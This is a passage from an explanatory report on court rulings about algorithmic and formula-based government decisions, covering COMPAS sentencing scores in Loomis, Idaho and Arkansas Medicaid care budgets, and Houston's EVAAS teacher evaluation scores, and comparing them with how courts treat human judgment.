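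The justices agreed that a score that determined the sentence would raise a due process problem, but they thought a score used alongside other evidence gave the judge more information for fitting the sentence to the individual. They expected judges to disregard a score that did not suit the defendant, as corrections staff do. The corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases. The objection that a score generalizes from earlier cases is not unique to COMPAS, because a probation officer or psychologist who predicts reoffending does the same.

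Finally, Loomis argued that COMPAS took gender into account, although Wisconsin judges may not base a sentence on gender. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how the program used gender. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it assessed men and women alike and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The justices held that using gender made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often on average, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

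They took that test from a 2010 case in which a judge had criticized a father for being unemployed while his child's mother worked. He too had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on gender, and he too failed. The burden of proof was the same with and without software, but the justices may have been more lenient toward gender-based reasoning when it came from COMPAS. A judge who openly gave a man a longer sentence because men reoffend more often would be relying on gender. If Loomis was right about the formula, COMPAS used the same inference to calculate his score.

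### The limits and the written warning

Although Loomis lost, the justices restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may consider the scores when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set for probation or supervision. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Even when a judge is deciding whether supervision would be safe, a score may not be the determinative factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

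Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and include a written warning on five points:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rely on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
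- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- COMPAS was meant for corrections departments' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply because they overlap. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether someone can live safely in the community but not when deciding whether to send him to prison, and if the answer to the first question is no, he usually goes to prison. Loomis's judge had named the scores among his reasons for ruling out probation, but the justices concluded that he had given them "little or no weight". They relied heavily on what he said at the later hearing, which they considered consistent with the sentencing transcript. Under *Chenery*, a federal agency could not have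 defended its decision with an explanation given afterward.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. She worried that trial judges would misread the ruling because the majority had used the two words interchangeably. The distinction is hard to enforce because a judge can say afterwards that a score made no difference.

### Doubts about the warning

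Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but would have required trial judges to discuss COMPAS's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, so that appeals courts had reasoning to review. One study she cited found that a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. If so, courts could have had predictions of similar quality that any defendant could check.

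She also admitted that the justices did not understand COMPAS. They had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked but got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy. The majority refused without giving a reason, even though its opinion cites the company's publications. Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake because "the court needed all the help it could get".

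The *Harvard Law Review* comment *State v. Loomis* (2017) argued that the written warning would not make judges truly skeptical of the scores. Judges would learn that studies had "raised questions" about how the scores treat minority offenders, but not which studies or how serious the problem was. ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labeled black defendants who did not reoffend as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white ones. A judge without such figures cannot tell how much to discount a score, and might discount it too much. Judges also cannot work this out themselves while the method is secret.

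The comment also describes pressure to use the scores. Some states require them, and the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal law, endorses sentencing based on such evidence. People also tend to trust numbers from experts and to "anchor" on the first figure they see, even if they know it is weak, an effect that researchers have since tested in experiments. The comment recommends stricter measures, such as excluding secret tools or restricting them until there are more studies. Its argument is mostly a prediction about how judges would react, and *Loomis* offers little evidence either way, because the trial judge had not seen the full warning when he passed sentence.

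### The psychiatrists in *Barefoot*

Courts accepted human predictions of dangerousness long before COMPAS. The best-known example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Before the jury could impose the death penalty, it had to find a probability that he would commit further violent crimes.

Prosecutors called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson. Neither had examined Barefoot or asked to. They answered a long hypothetical question about a man with his record, which included four earlier convictions, all for nonviolent offenses. Holbrook said the man would probably be violent again. Grigson put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute" and rated him "above ten" on a ten-point scale of sociopaths. The jury decided on a death sentence after an hour.

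The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists were wrong in about two out of three predictions of long-term violence. The majority did not dispute the figure. Justice Byron White wrote that the critics did not claim that psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and that excluding their testimony would be like asking the Court "to disinvent the wheel". He reasoned that judges and parole boards already made such predictions every day, and that if ordinary jurors could make them, it made little sense to exclude doctors. He mainly trusted lawyers to expose bad testimony through cross-examination and opposing experts, and he thought Grigson's certainty made him easier to discredit. Barefoot's lawyers had called no expert at the sentencing hearing, and Texas law at the time provided $500 for investigation and experts when a defendant was poor.

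Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, thought testimony that was wrong two times out of three might be tolerable in a lawsuit over money, but not when someone's life was at stake. He argued that jurors would trust a psychiatrist too much for cross-examination to correct their view. He also cited research showing that statistical predictions of violence were more reliable than clinical ones and could be made by anyone with the right statistics.

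### Whether the score met more caution

The courts were much more cautious about COMPAS than about the psychiatrists, judging by the conditions they imposed. The Wisconsin justices ruled out some uses of the scores, required a written warning and told judges to give independent reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court imposed no such conditions on Holbrook and Grigson, although the penalty was death and neither man had met the defendant. If Blackmun was right about statistical prediction, the courts put more conditions on the more reliable method. The published figures cannot confirm that COMPAS was more reliable, because its score of 0.70 and the psychiatrists' success rate of one in three measure different things.

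The two courts tolerated error about equally. Neither set a minimum accuracy, and each upheld the sentence despite evidence that the predictions were often wrong.

Some of the extra caution probably has nothing to do with software. *Barefoot* reached the Supreme Court as a federal challenge to a state sentence, where the only question was whether the Constitution barred the testimony. The Wisconsin justices, by contrast, supervise their state's trial courts and can dictate what goes into a presentence report. The decisions are 33 years apart. Barefoot's lawyers could also question the psychiatrists in front of the jury, but nobody could question the formula, so the warning may partly have made up for that missing safeguard.

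A judge's own prediction is a closer comparison. The Wisconsin justices complained that decisions about treatment and supervision had often depended on "a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice". Judges must give reasons for a sentence, but nobody has to warn them in writing that their intuition is untested or may be harsher on minority defendants. In that respect, *Loomis* requires more disclosure about a formula than about a person making the same prediction.

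### Indiana and Iowa

Indiana's highest court had been more receptive to such scores six years before *Loomis*. Anthony Malenchik objected that his sentencing judge had mentioned his scores on two questionnaires, one about his needs and risk of reoffending, the other about substance abuse. In the opinion, excerpted in the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Malenchik v. State* (2010), Justice Brent Dickson classed such tools as "evidence-based practice", meaning professional practice supported by the best research. The court held that scores are not aggravating or mitigating circumstances and may not determine the length of a sentence, but may help a judge decide how the offender should serve it. The Wisconsin justices later cited this distinction.

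Within those limits, Indiana's justices let trial judges decide how much weight to give the tools. The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used* quotes Dickson as deferring to trial judges' "sound discernment and discretion" on that question. The court upheld a convicted child molester's eight-year sentence on the same grounds in a companion case.

The score seems to have mattered more in the Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018) than in *Loomis*. Guise had pleaded guilty to burglary after breaking into his former girlfriend's apartment, and prosecutors recommended probation. His presentence report included one sentence about a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised, which indicated that he needed intensive supervision. The judge told him this was why she would not accept the plea agreement, and sent him to prison for up to ten years.

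An Iowa appeals court overturned Guise's sentence because no statute authorized the use of the risk assessment tool at sentencing. The Iowa Supreme Court reinstated the sentence. Guise had not made that argument, and he had not raised his due process objection before the trial judge, so the justices declined to decide whether the tool was constitutional. They resolved two similar cases the same way that day. *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (American Judges Association, 2018) quotes the law professor Doug Berman as saying that the court "dodges" the issue. The result is weak evidence of how Iowa judges view algorithms, because a defendant who fails to object to a probation officer's opinion normally loses as well.

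Justice Brent Appel agreed with the result but thought due process might require more than a bare conclusion from a tool. He compared risk scores to the FBI's bullet-matching evidence, which experts had presented for years without explaining how weak a "match" was, and noted that Iowa already required statistical probabilities alongside a DNA match. He was asking courts to apply a lesson they had learned from human experts to software. He also thought a competent defense lawyer should have known by 2017 how to challenge a risk score.

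### Canada's duty to check

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the prison service. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), had spent more than 30 years in prison for murder and attempted murder. Staff had used results from some of five psychological and statistical tools when deciding on his security level, temporary absences and parole. They included a psychopathy checklist and several scales for predicting violent or sexual reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people.

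A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about offenders as accurate as possible. The service had known since 2000 about concerns that the tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners. It had studied other tools and stopped using them because of such concerns, but it had done no research on these five. The judges held, by seven votes to two, that it had broken the statute. To keep using the tools, it had to find out whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners.

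Government lawyers had defended the tools as more objective than a clinician's opinion. Justice Richard Wagner answered that this was "all the more reason" to require steps to ensure accuracy. The statute covers any information about an offender, including a psychologist's unaided opinion, but Wagner's reasoning suggests that an agency that claims scientific support for a number takes on a duty to have that support.

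An appeals court had ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools gave false results. The Supreme Court required him to show only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps. This shifted much of the practical burden to the service, which had the data and could do the research. Wisconsin's only response to its own lack of local testing had been to tell judges about it.

The difference came from the statute rather than from a stricter constitution. All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, partly because he had no evidence that the tools overstated the risk that Indigenous prisoners posed. His own expert could not say whether the bias was trivial or severe. His statutory claim won him only a formal declaration, and he would still have to ask a court to review any particular decision about him, according to the plain-language summary by Supreme Court of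 Canada staff, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018).

### Appeals in 2025 and 2026

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so there is no national ruling on the matter. Lu (2025), a student author in a Princeton law journal, calls precedent on these tools still relatively limited and *Loomis* its foundation, although *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin courts. In an advisory comment in the California Courts' *California Rules of Court 2025* (2025), a committee quotes the Wisconsin justices' expectation that judges will use their discretion with each defendant. The committee adds that judges should not base a decision solely on a score and may depart from it.

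Recent appeals have mostly gone against defendants. In March 2025 the Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) upheld Ryan Allen's sentence. Allen had objected that his risk assessment counted his unemployment before prison, although he now had a prison job, but the judges found that the trial court had properly exercised its discretion. A month earlier, in *State of Iowa v. Joseph Steven Tyler Harris* (2025), the same court refused to consider a challenge to a risk assessment because, as in *Guise*, the defendant had not preserved it for appeal. Neither ruling depended on whether the tool predicted accurately.

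Indiana's limit on using scores to set the length of a sentence may also be weakening. In *Andrew Rashawn Crossley v. State of Indiana* (August 2026), the Indiana Court of Appeals considered a claim that a sentence was inappropriate, and one issue was how the defendant's risk scores bore on his character. If a court reviewing a sentence counts a high score as evidence of bad character, it comes close to using the score to justify the sentence's length, which *Malenchik* does not allow.

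## Medicaid care budgets set by formula in Idaho and Arkansas

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis could have ignored his risk scores, but care managers in Idaho could approve only services that fit within the yearly budgets a formula set for disabled adults. People who lost money under the formula sued the state in January 2012. Their case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, led a federal judge to look closely at how the state had built the formula, and it is still open.

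Medicaid is the public health insurance program for low-income Americans, which the states run under federal rules. Idaho uses part of the money for help at home, so that adults with developmental disabilities can avoid living in institutions. This home-care program had 3,288 participants in July 2013. One was K.W., a 30-year-old man with severe epilepsy and a functional age of 15 months, whose doctors had concluded that he needed monitoring around the clock. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2014) for him and the other participants, alleging that the state had cut some budgets by as much as 42% without explanation.

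### How the software calculated a budget

Each year an assessor who worked for a contractor visited the participant, usually with a relative or guardian present, and read any medical records. The assessor ticked boxes on a six-page inventory of needs that included hearing, medication, dressing and living situation. Toileting had four options, from "independent" to "total support". The assessor then typed the answers into a form, and the department's software assigned a dollar amount to each.

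The software started with a figure called the constant, then added or subtracted amounts. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho used the 2011–2012 budget of one plaintiff, K.C., as an example. Her constant was $24,476.75. When the assessor entered her age, the software subtracted $3,190.68, leaving $21,286.07. It then added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94. The software added and subtracted further amounts for her other answers to reach the final budget.

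Anyone with the list of amounts could redo this sum on paper. In July 2011, the department changed the weights, dropped some questions, including whether a person needed help with mobility, and cut the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. The new formula added money back for living situation, which could offset the lower constant, but many budgets fell that autumn.

The department claimed that the reasons for the cuts were "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho's page on *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The secrecy in *Loomis* belonged to a company that sold its software, but Idaho had built this formula itself from its own records, which makes it harder to see what the secrecy protected. The department eventually agreed to drop the claim. It accepted an injunction barring cuts until it let people copy the documents behind their budgets, and later a judgment letting participants and the public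 inspect and copy the formula. The judges therefore spent their time on other questions, starting with the letters that announced the cuts.

### Notices that gave a number and no reason

The 2011 notices to participants mentioned the inventory and a review of the case file and gave a budget figure, but did not explain why the figure had dropped. Winmill blocked the cuts in February 2012, and the department agreed to restore the old budgets until he approved a better notice. Its first new draft described in general terms how the software worked and attached the participant's own calculation. He rejected it because a participant could read the calculation and still not know why the budget differed from last year's. In 2014 he rejected a second draft and extended the injunction to everyone in the program, and the department appealed.

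In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the injunction. The department argued that participants had not yet lost anything, because calculating a budget takes nothing away until a care manager refuses a service. The judges answered that the budget effectively capped services, so a lower budget already took away the participant's right to the same level of care. The department also argued that nobody could expect a budget to last more than a year, since it reassessed everyone annually. The judges replied that a state cannot shrink a property right by pointing to its own procedures for changing it. Finally, the department said that participants might get the money back on appeal. The judges thought it illogical for the existence of a hearing to deprive people of the notice they needed to prepare for it.

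The appeals judges held that due process requires an agency to give its reasons "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense". They took that rule from a 1992 case that relied on *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the U.S. Supreme Court required New York officials to hold hearings before cutting off people's welfare payments. The judges did not consider whether the formula was accurate. An official who cut K.W.'s budget on instinct and sent him only the new figure would also have broken this rule.

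Even when the department tried, a formula was hard to explain to participants, who read on average at a fifth-grade level. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (D. Idaho 2021), the two sides argued over one sentence in a letter to participants. The department's wording was arguably more precise but would have raised the sentence to an eleventh-grade reading level, and Judge Winmill chose the simpler version.

### The records behind the formula

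By 2016 the plaintiffs' lawyers had the formula and had questioned the department's staff under oath. Their evidence let Judge Winmill examine the data as well as the notices.

To set the dollar amounts, the department collected 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. Staff threw out about 1,300 of them because they were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nobody in the state's systems, and others were incomplete or absurd, such as one showing a budget of $24 million. Staff loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733. They did not find out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that the other 265 were missing needs assessments.

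The formula therefore rested on about a fifth of the original records. Winmill's opinion puts the unused share at 66%, which seems to count only the records left after the first 1,300 were removed. The department answered that 733 was still a statistically significant sample. He allowed that this might be true but thought so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to poor quality control. A large sample also does not correct for uneven coverage, and he cited testimony from the department's own research analyst that the region around the city of Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, probably because its record-keeping had changed.

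The department also admitted that the formula gave some people too little. A program manager estimated that about 15% of the roughly 3,600 participants, or 540 people, might need a higher budget. The analyst put the figure at up to 10%, or 360 people. The department pointed out that the average participant used less than the full budget. Winmill replied that averages "do not negate specifics", since the fact that most participants have enough does not help those whose budgets fall short.

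Staff knew they should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. They had never counted how many people received too little. The program manager said the department had always meant to test the formula but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

The most quoted figure from the case concerns a step that the department had since abolished. Staff used to reconsider the software's figure for some participants, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. This is not an error rate for the whole formula, because the participants whose budgets were reconsidered were presumably those with the most reason to complain, and a reviewer who raised a budget may have been generous rather than right. Still, the reviewers usually disagreed with the software, and always or nearly always in the participant's favor if the other 38% of budgets stayed the same. Winmill concluded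 that the formula's reliability was in serious doubt and that the way the department corrected its errors was therefore "vitally important".

### An appeal that could not correct the errors

For about a third of participants, an appeal was the only way to challenge a budget. A program manager, Jean Christensen or a colleague, first reviewed the file and could raise the budget only if the participant needed more money for "health and safety". The phrase came from a 2011 state law, but neither the legislature nor the department had defined it, and Christensen applied her own judgment. If she refused an increase, she told the participant without giving a reason. A hearing officer could then send the case back but could not change the budget.

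Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and few could prepare an appeal alone. Service coordinators might have helped them, but would have had to do most of the work unpaid. When a lawyer asked Christensen what the department did to ensure that someone without family, a guardian or a willing volunteer could appeal, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

The department also kept some of the evidence behind participants' budgets out of hearings. Some of the numbers that went into the software came from a separate booklet of about 20 pages, the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised (SIB-R), in which the assessor rated how well a person could do things like copy a circle or ask for food at the table. The assessor added up the ratings by hand, and a few points could move a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at their answers in the booklet but not copy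 them. Its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said copying would cost it money and let people prepare for the test.

Winmill weighed these interests under the *Mathews v. Eldridge* test. The publisher's losses seemed manageable because a hearing could use only the scoring pages, and a protective order could keep them confidential. Without the booklet, a participant could not prove that an assessor had made a mistake, and Winmill noted that the department did not argue otherwise.

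He found two kinds of due process violation. The appeal process failed because participants had no written standard, no reasons, no reliable help and no access to the booklet. The formula failed because its unreliability "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". He ordered the department to file four plans within 90 days:

- a plan for participants to see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them in an appeal
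- a plan to make sure that every participant has a suitable person committed to helping with the appeal
- a plan defining "health and safety" and the documents needed to prove it
- a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly

Winmill wrote that he was "not requiring perfection" but did not say how many errors would be acceptable. He also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that limiting their budgets was in itself disability discrimination. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the formula, so he told the parties to work out a fix together. His reasoning suggests that a formula with a similar error rate could survive if the department tested it and ran an appeals process that caught the mistakes.

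In the same ruling the judge rejected a third draft of the notice, this time because it could leave out the human assessor's reasons. The draft had a box that an assessor could tick to show that she had "verified" a change in someone's abilities. An assessor who had relied on another person's comments could tick it without giving an explanation, and the participant would not know why she thought he had improved.

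### The secret manual

Winmill approved a settlement in January 2017. The department promised a new way of setting budgets, with 2019 as the goal. Until then it would keep each person's budget at its highest level since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, and it would pay trained helpers to assist with appeals. The injunction had restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*.

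The department missed the 2019 goal and then Winmill's June 2022 deadline. As a replacement, it chose the Supports Intensity Scale, Adult Version (SIS-A), published by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). An assessor interviews the participant about 49 activities and rates each from 0 to 4 on the type of support needed, how often it is needed, and for how long each day. The two try to agree on every rating. The department planned to drop the statistical model that had caused the earlier problems and instead read each budget from a table of services and hours, based on the participant's support level and choice of housing and services.

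AAIDD refused to let participants see the user's manual "under any circumstances". The department asked the court for permission to withhold it, arguing that participants would get enough from the notice, which would list every rating and the key for turning a person's needs into a rating. In August 2023, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho denied the request in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. She called the assessment "a black box for participants", who would see some inputs and outputs but not how one led to the other. Only the manual set out what an assessor should consider when rating, for instance, how much help someone needs to interact with people in the community, so a participant who could not read it could not effectively cross-examine the assessor.

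Dale suggested that the department release the manual, or the information in it, to people whose budgets fell, or give them an independent trained assessor who had access to the manual and could testify. She did not require the department to give everyone the manual. She also noted that AAIDD sold it on its public website, where nothing explicitly prevented anyone from buying a copy.

The ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023) reports that a US Senate committee featured the case in a hearing on artificial intelligence in government. The tools in the case were a list of dollar amounts and a structured interview. Dale mentioned the scoring software as part of the black box, but most of the material she wanted participants to see was instructions for human interviewers. Her ruling supports a right to see the standards behind a judgment, whether software or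 a person applies them. It would be harder to apply to a trained model that has no written standards to disclose.

Because of the disclosure, AAIDD stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to choose another tool. The court confirmed Dale's ruling in spring 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). In November 2024, Winmill appointed a special master, an outside expert who reports to the judge, to help the parties find a replacement.

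In March 2025 Winmill found the department in contempt for failing to carry out the settlement. The department blamed conditions attached to federal pandemic funding, AAIDD's refusal, and the plaintiffs' refusal to approve some of its plans. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (D. Idaho 2025), he called whether the department had substantially complied "a close call", but concluded that it had not taken every reasonable step. He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring and denied their other requests.

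People in Idaho still disagree about who caused the delay. According to a document in the Idaho Legislature's committee minutes (2026), the department was close to finishing in early 2022, until the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns late that spring. Winmill dates the dispute over the manual to 2021. The state held public sessions on choosing a tool in September 2025, and in November 2025 the ACLU of Idaho reported that no new system was in place. More than fourteen years after the first lawsuit, the main lasting effect of the 2011 formula is a freeze on cuts.

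### Arkansas replaces its nurses

Arkansas Medicaid also pays for care at home, measured in hours of help from an attendant. According to the plaintiffs in the Arkansas Supreme Court case *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), nurses had used their professional discretion for about 17 years to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, was among those who lost approved care, according to a 2016 order of the U.S. District Court. He and others then sued in state court, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43% and that the remaining hours would not meet their needs.

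The plaintiffs mainly challenged how the state had adopted the algorithm. A state agency must notify the public and take comments before it makes a general rule. The plaintiffs said the department's notice had never disclosed that a new method would replace the nurses' judgment. A trial judge thought they would probably win and temporarily stopped the department from reducing their hours.

The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. It agreed that the plaintiffs had shown a likelihood of success and that losing the care would do them irreparable harm, and it held that they did not have to use the department's appeals process first. Because the order was temporary, the justices did not decide whether the rule was valid or assess the quality of the algorithm.

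In the trial court's final decision on May 14, 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given adequate public notice and barred it from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. Within days, the department responded with an emergency rule that would let it use the algorithm without notice (Associated Press, 2018). Griffen suspended the emergency rule and held the department in contempt. He found that the rule probably did not meet the legal requirements for an emergency and that, without the suspension, recipients would lose hours of care before anyone considered their comments, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

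In 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the court reasoned that Griffen had barred the algorithm only until the department adopted a rule, and that the emergency rule counted as one. The newspaper reported that 8,800 people were in the program.

None of these rulings determined whether the algorithm placed people in the right tier, whether each tier provided enough hours, or whether the nurses had been more accurate. The finding of irreparable harm comes closest, but it concerned what would happen to a few plaintiffs who lost care. An average cut of 43% could mean that the algorithm gave too little care, that the nurses had given too much, or that the state wanted to spend less and chose tiers to match. To distinguish these explanations, a court would have needed an independent measure of how much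 care people needed, and nobody had to produce one in a dispute about public notice.

### What courts ask of people who make these decisions

Courts had imposed similar duties on human decision-makers long before these formulas. Under *Goldberg*, a welfare office that ends someone's benefits must give its reasons and let the person confront the witnesses against them. In *White v. Roughton* (1976), which Winmill cited, a federal appeals court told a local welfare official to write down the personal standards that he and his staff had been applying. Federal Medicaid rules also require a state that reduces services to give its reasons and offer a hearing, whether a nurse or a computer made the decision.

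The Idaho case allows a comparison with human judgment because Christensen's "health and safety" review involved no software. Winmill found that the review violated due process because she had no written standard and gave no reasons. He treated the people and the formula alike on notice, standards and access to evidence.

Arkansas is a weaker comparison because the litigation began when the algorithm replaced the nurses, so the judges never had to review a nurse's allocation. The algorithm required public comment, which the nurses' decisions had not, because it applied a fixed table of hours to everyone and was therefore a general rule rather than a decision about one patient. The same requirement would have applied if the state had printed the table on paper and told the nurses to follow it.

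The 2011 changes in Idaho are further evidence that judges did not object to formulas as such. The department was using an earlier version of the same software before July 2011, and the injunction restored budgets from that period. Plaintiffs who wanted their old budgets back were, in effect, asking for the older formula's results. The settlement then required the department to develop a new budget tool, and nobody proposed going back to unaided judgment.

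### Where the formula met closer scrutiny

In one respect, Winmill examined the Idaho formula more closely than judges usually examine people. He looked at how many records went into it, which region they missed and how often it set budgets too low. In *Barefoot*, the Court did not require proof that the psychiatrists' past predictions were accurate enough, while Winmill was troubled by budgets that were too low for 10 to 15% of participants. The comparison is imperfect because the psychiatrists in *Barefoot* could be cross-examined, and Idaho's participants had no working substitute for cross-examination.

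Part of the difference comes from the type of lawsuit. Because the Idaho plaintiffs brought a due process claim, the judge had to weigh the risk of error, and the plaintiffs could question staff under oath, which companies challenging an EPA model normally cannot do. Idaho also explained its data less well than EPA had in the ethylene oxide case. Its staff had lost 265 records at the last step without finding out why.

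The rest of the difference probably comes from the formula itself, because it left evidence that a person's judgment does not. The lawyers could count the discarded records and compare the software's budgets with the reconsidered ones. They could not check Christensen's refusals this way, since she gave no reasons and the department had no measure of whether she was right. Winmill's order reflects this by requiring regular accuracy tests for the formula but only a written standard for the human reviewers. The department could test the reviewers too, for example by giving two of them the same files and seeing how often they agree.

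## Teacher evaluation scores in Houston

Teachers in Houston could lose their jobs over a score that neither they nor their school district could recalculate, whereas people who lost care in Idaho could eventually get the formula behind their budgets and recalculate them. When the teachers sued, a federal judge ruled that they were entitled to check the calculation. In the same opinion, he ruled that the district could use the scores even if they were a crude measure of teaching.

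### How a model scores a teacher

Value-added scoring is meant to estimate how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test results. A statistical model predicts each pupil's score, mainly from earlier tests, and the school credits or blames the teacher for the difference between the prediction and the actual result. The prediction is intended to avoid penalizing teachers whose pupils arrived already behind.

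Suppose a teacher has four pupils. The model predicts scores of 70, 75, 80 and 90, and the pupils get 68, 76, 75 and 87. The differences are −2, +1, −5 and −3, which average −2.25. The program divides this average by its standard error, a measure of how much the average would vary by chance. If the standard error is 1.2, the teacher's score is about −1.88. Houston rated scores from −2 up to −1 as "below" and scores under −2 as "well below", the lowest of five categories. If one pupil had scored a single point less, the teacher's score would have been about −2.08, which falls in the lowest category.

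Houston's scores came from the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which the district licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared pupils' growth with the statewide average for their grade or course, using much more complex calculations than those in this example.

### The secret score

Starting in the 2011–12 school year, students' results counted for up to half of a Houston teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district added low value-added scores to its official reasons for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and evaluated principals partly on whether the district met it. Over the next few years it "exited" between 20% and 25% of these teachers each year.

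The teachers' union and nine teachers sued the school district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered the district's request to end the case without a trial.

Texas law already gave a teacher facing dismissal a hearing, where she could see the evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The teachers argued that such a hearing was little use if nobody there could say whether the score was correct. Smith distinguished whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method from whether the score was a good measure of teaching. The procedural claim concerned only the calculation.

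SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which did not audit the scores. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert, the economist Jesse Rothstein, could not reproduce the scores either, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher did.

The district also told teachers it would not correct individual scores, since it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district and the rerun could change every other teacher's result. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's. Disclosure would therefore have been much harder than in Idaho.

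Smith relied on a 1982 ruling about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples had since been destroyed. The appeals court held that due process entitled the controllers to test the samples themselves, and that questioning the laboratory's director was not enough. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger case because drug testing was routine and widely accepted, while researchers still disagreed about value-added scores.

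The district replied that due process did not require it to put SAS out of business by exposing the company's trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. The district also argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument about secret risk scores in *Loomis*, but Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that a Houston hearing officer could freely ignore the score the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

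Smith refused to dismiss the claim, which no court had yet decided at trial. The union's president identified twelve members as losing their contracts over low scores, but all of them had resigned, retired or moved to other posts before a hearing. Smith held that a realistic threat to members' jobs was enough to seek an order against the policy.

### The same score under a lenient test

The teachers also claimed that the scores were too poor a measure for the district to use at all. This was a substantive due process claim, which concerns limits on what a government may do to people even if its procedures are fair. Unless a policy affects a fundamental right or a protected group such as a racial minority, judges ask only whether it is rationally related to a legitimate purpose.

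The teachers said that EVAAS was biased against teachers with certain types and sizes of class, and that its scores swung widely from year to year and often conflicted with other measures of teaching. But Rothstein had conceded under oath that there was "pretty good evidence" of a correlation between EVAAS scores and a teacher's effect on test results. Smith assumed that the criticisms were correct and still ruled for the district, because governments may use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results".

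The equal protection claim failed for the same reason. The teachers had also alleged that supervisors had to adjust teachers' classroom ratings to match the EVAAS scores, which the district denied. Smith found enough evidence for a genuine dispute, but he did not think the practice amounted to an unconstitutional classification of teachers. He also rejected the claim that the system was too vague, because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score.

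Smith therefore scrutinized the tool closely in one respect and lightly in another. He wanted teachers to be able to find an error of a hundredth of a point, but he let the district decide whether the score was worth calculating. Under this reasoning, a district could use a weak measure to dismiss teachers, provided the teachers could confirm that it was calculated correctly. Winmill had gone further in Idaho, where he treated the formula's unreliability as a due process violation in itself.

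### The settlement

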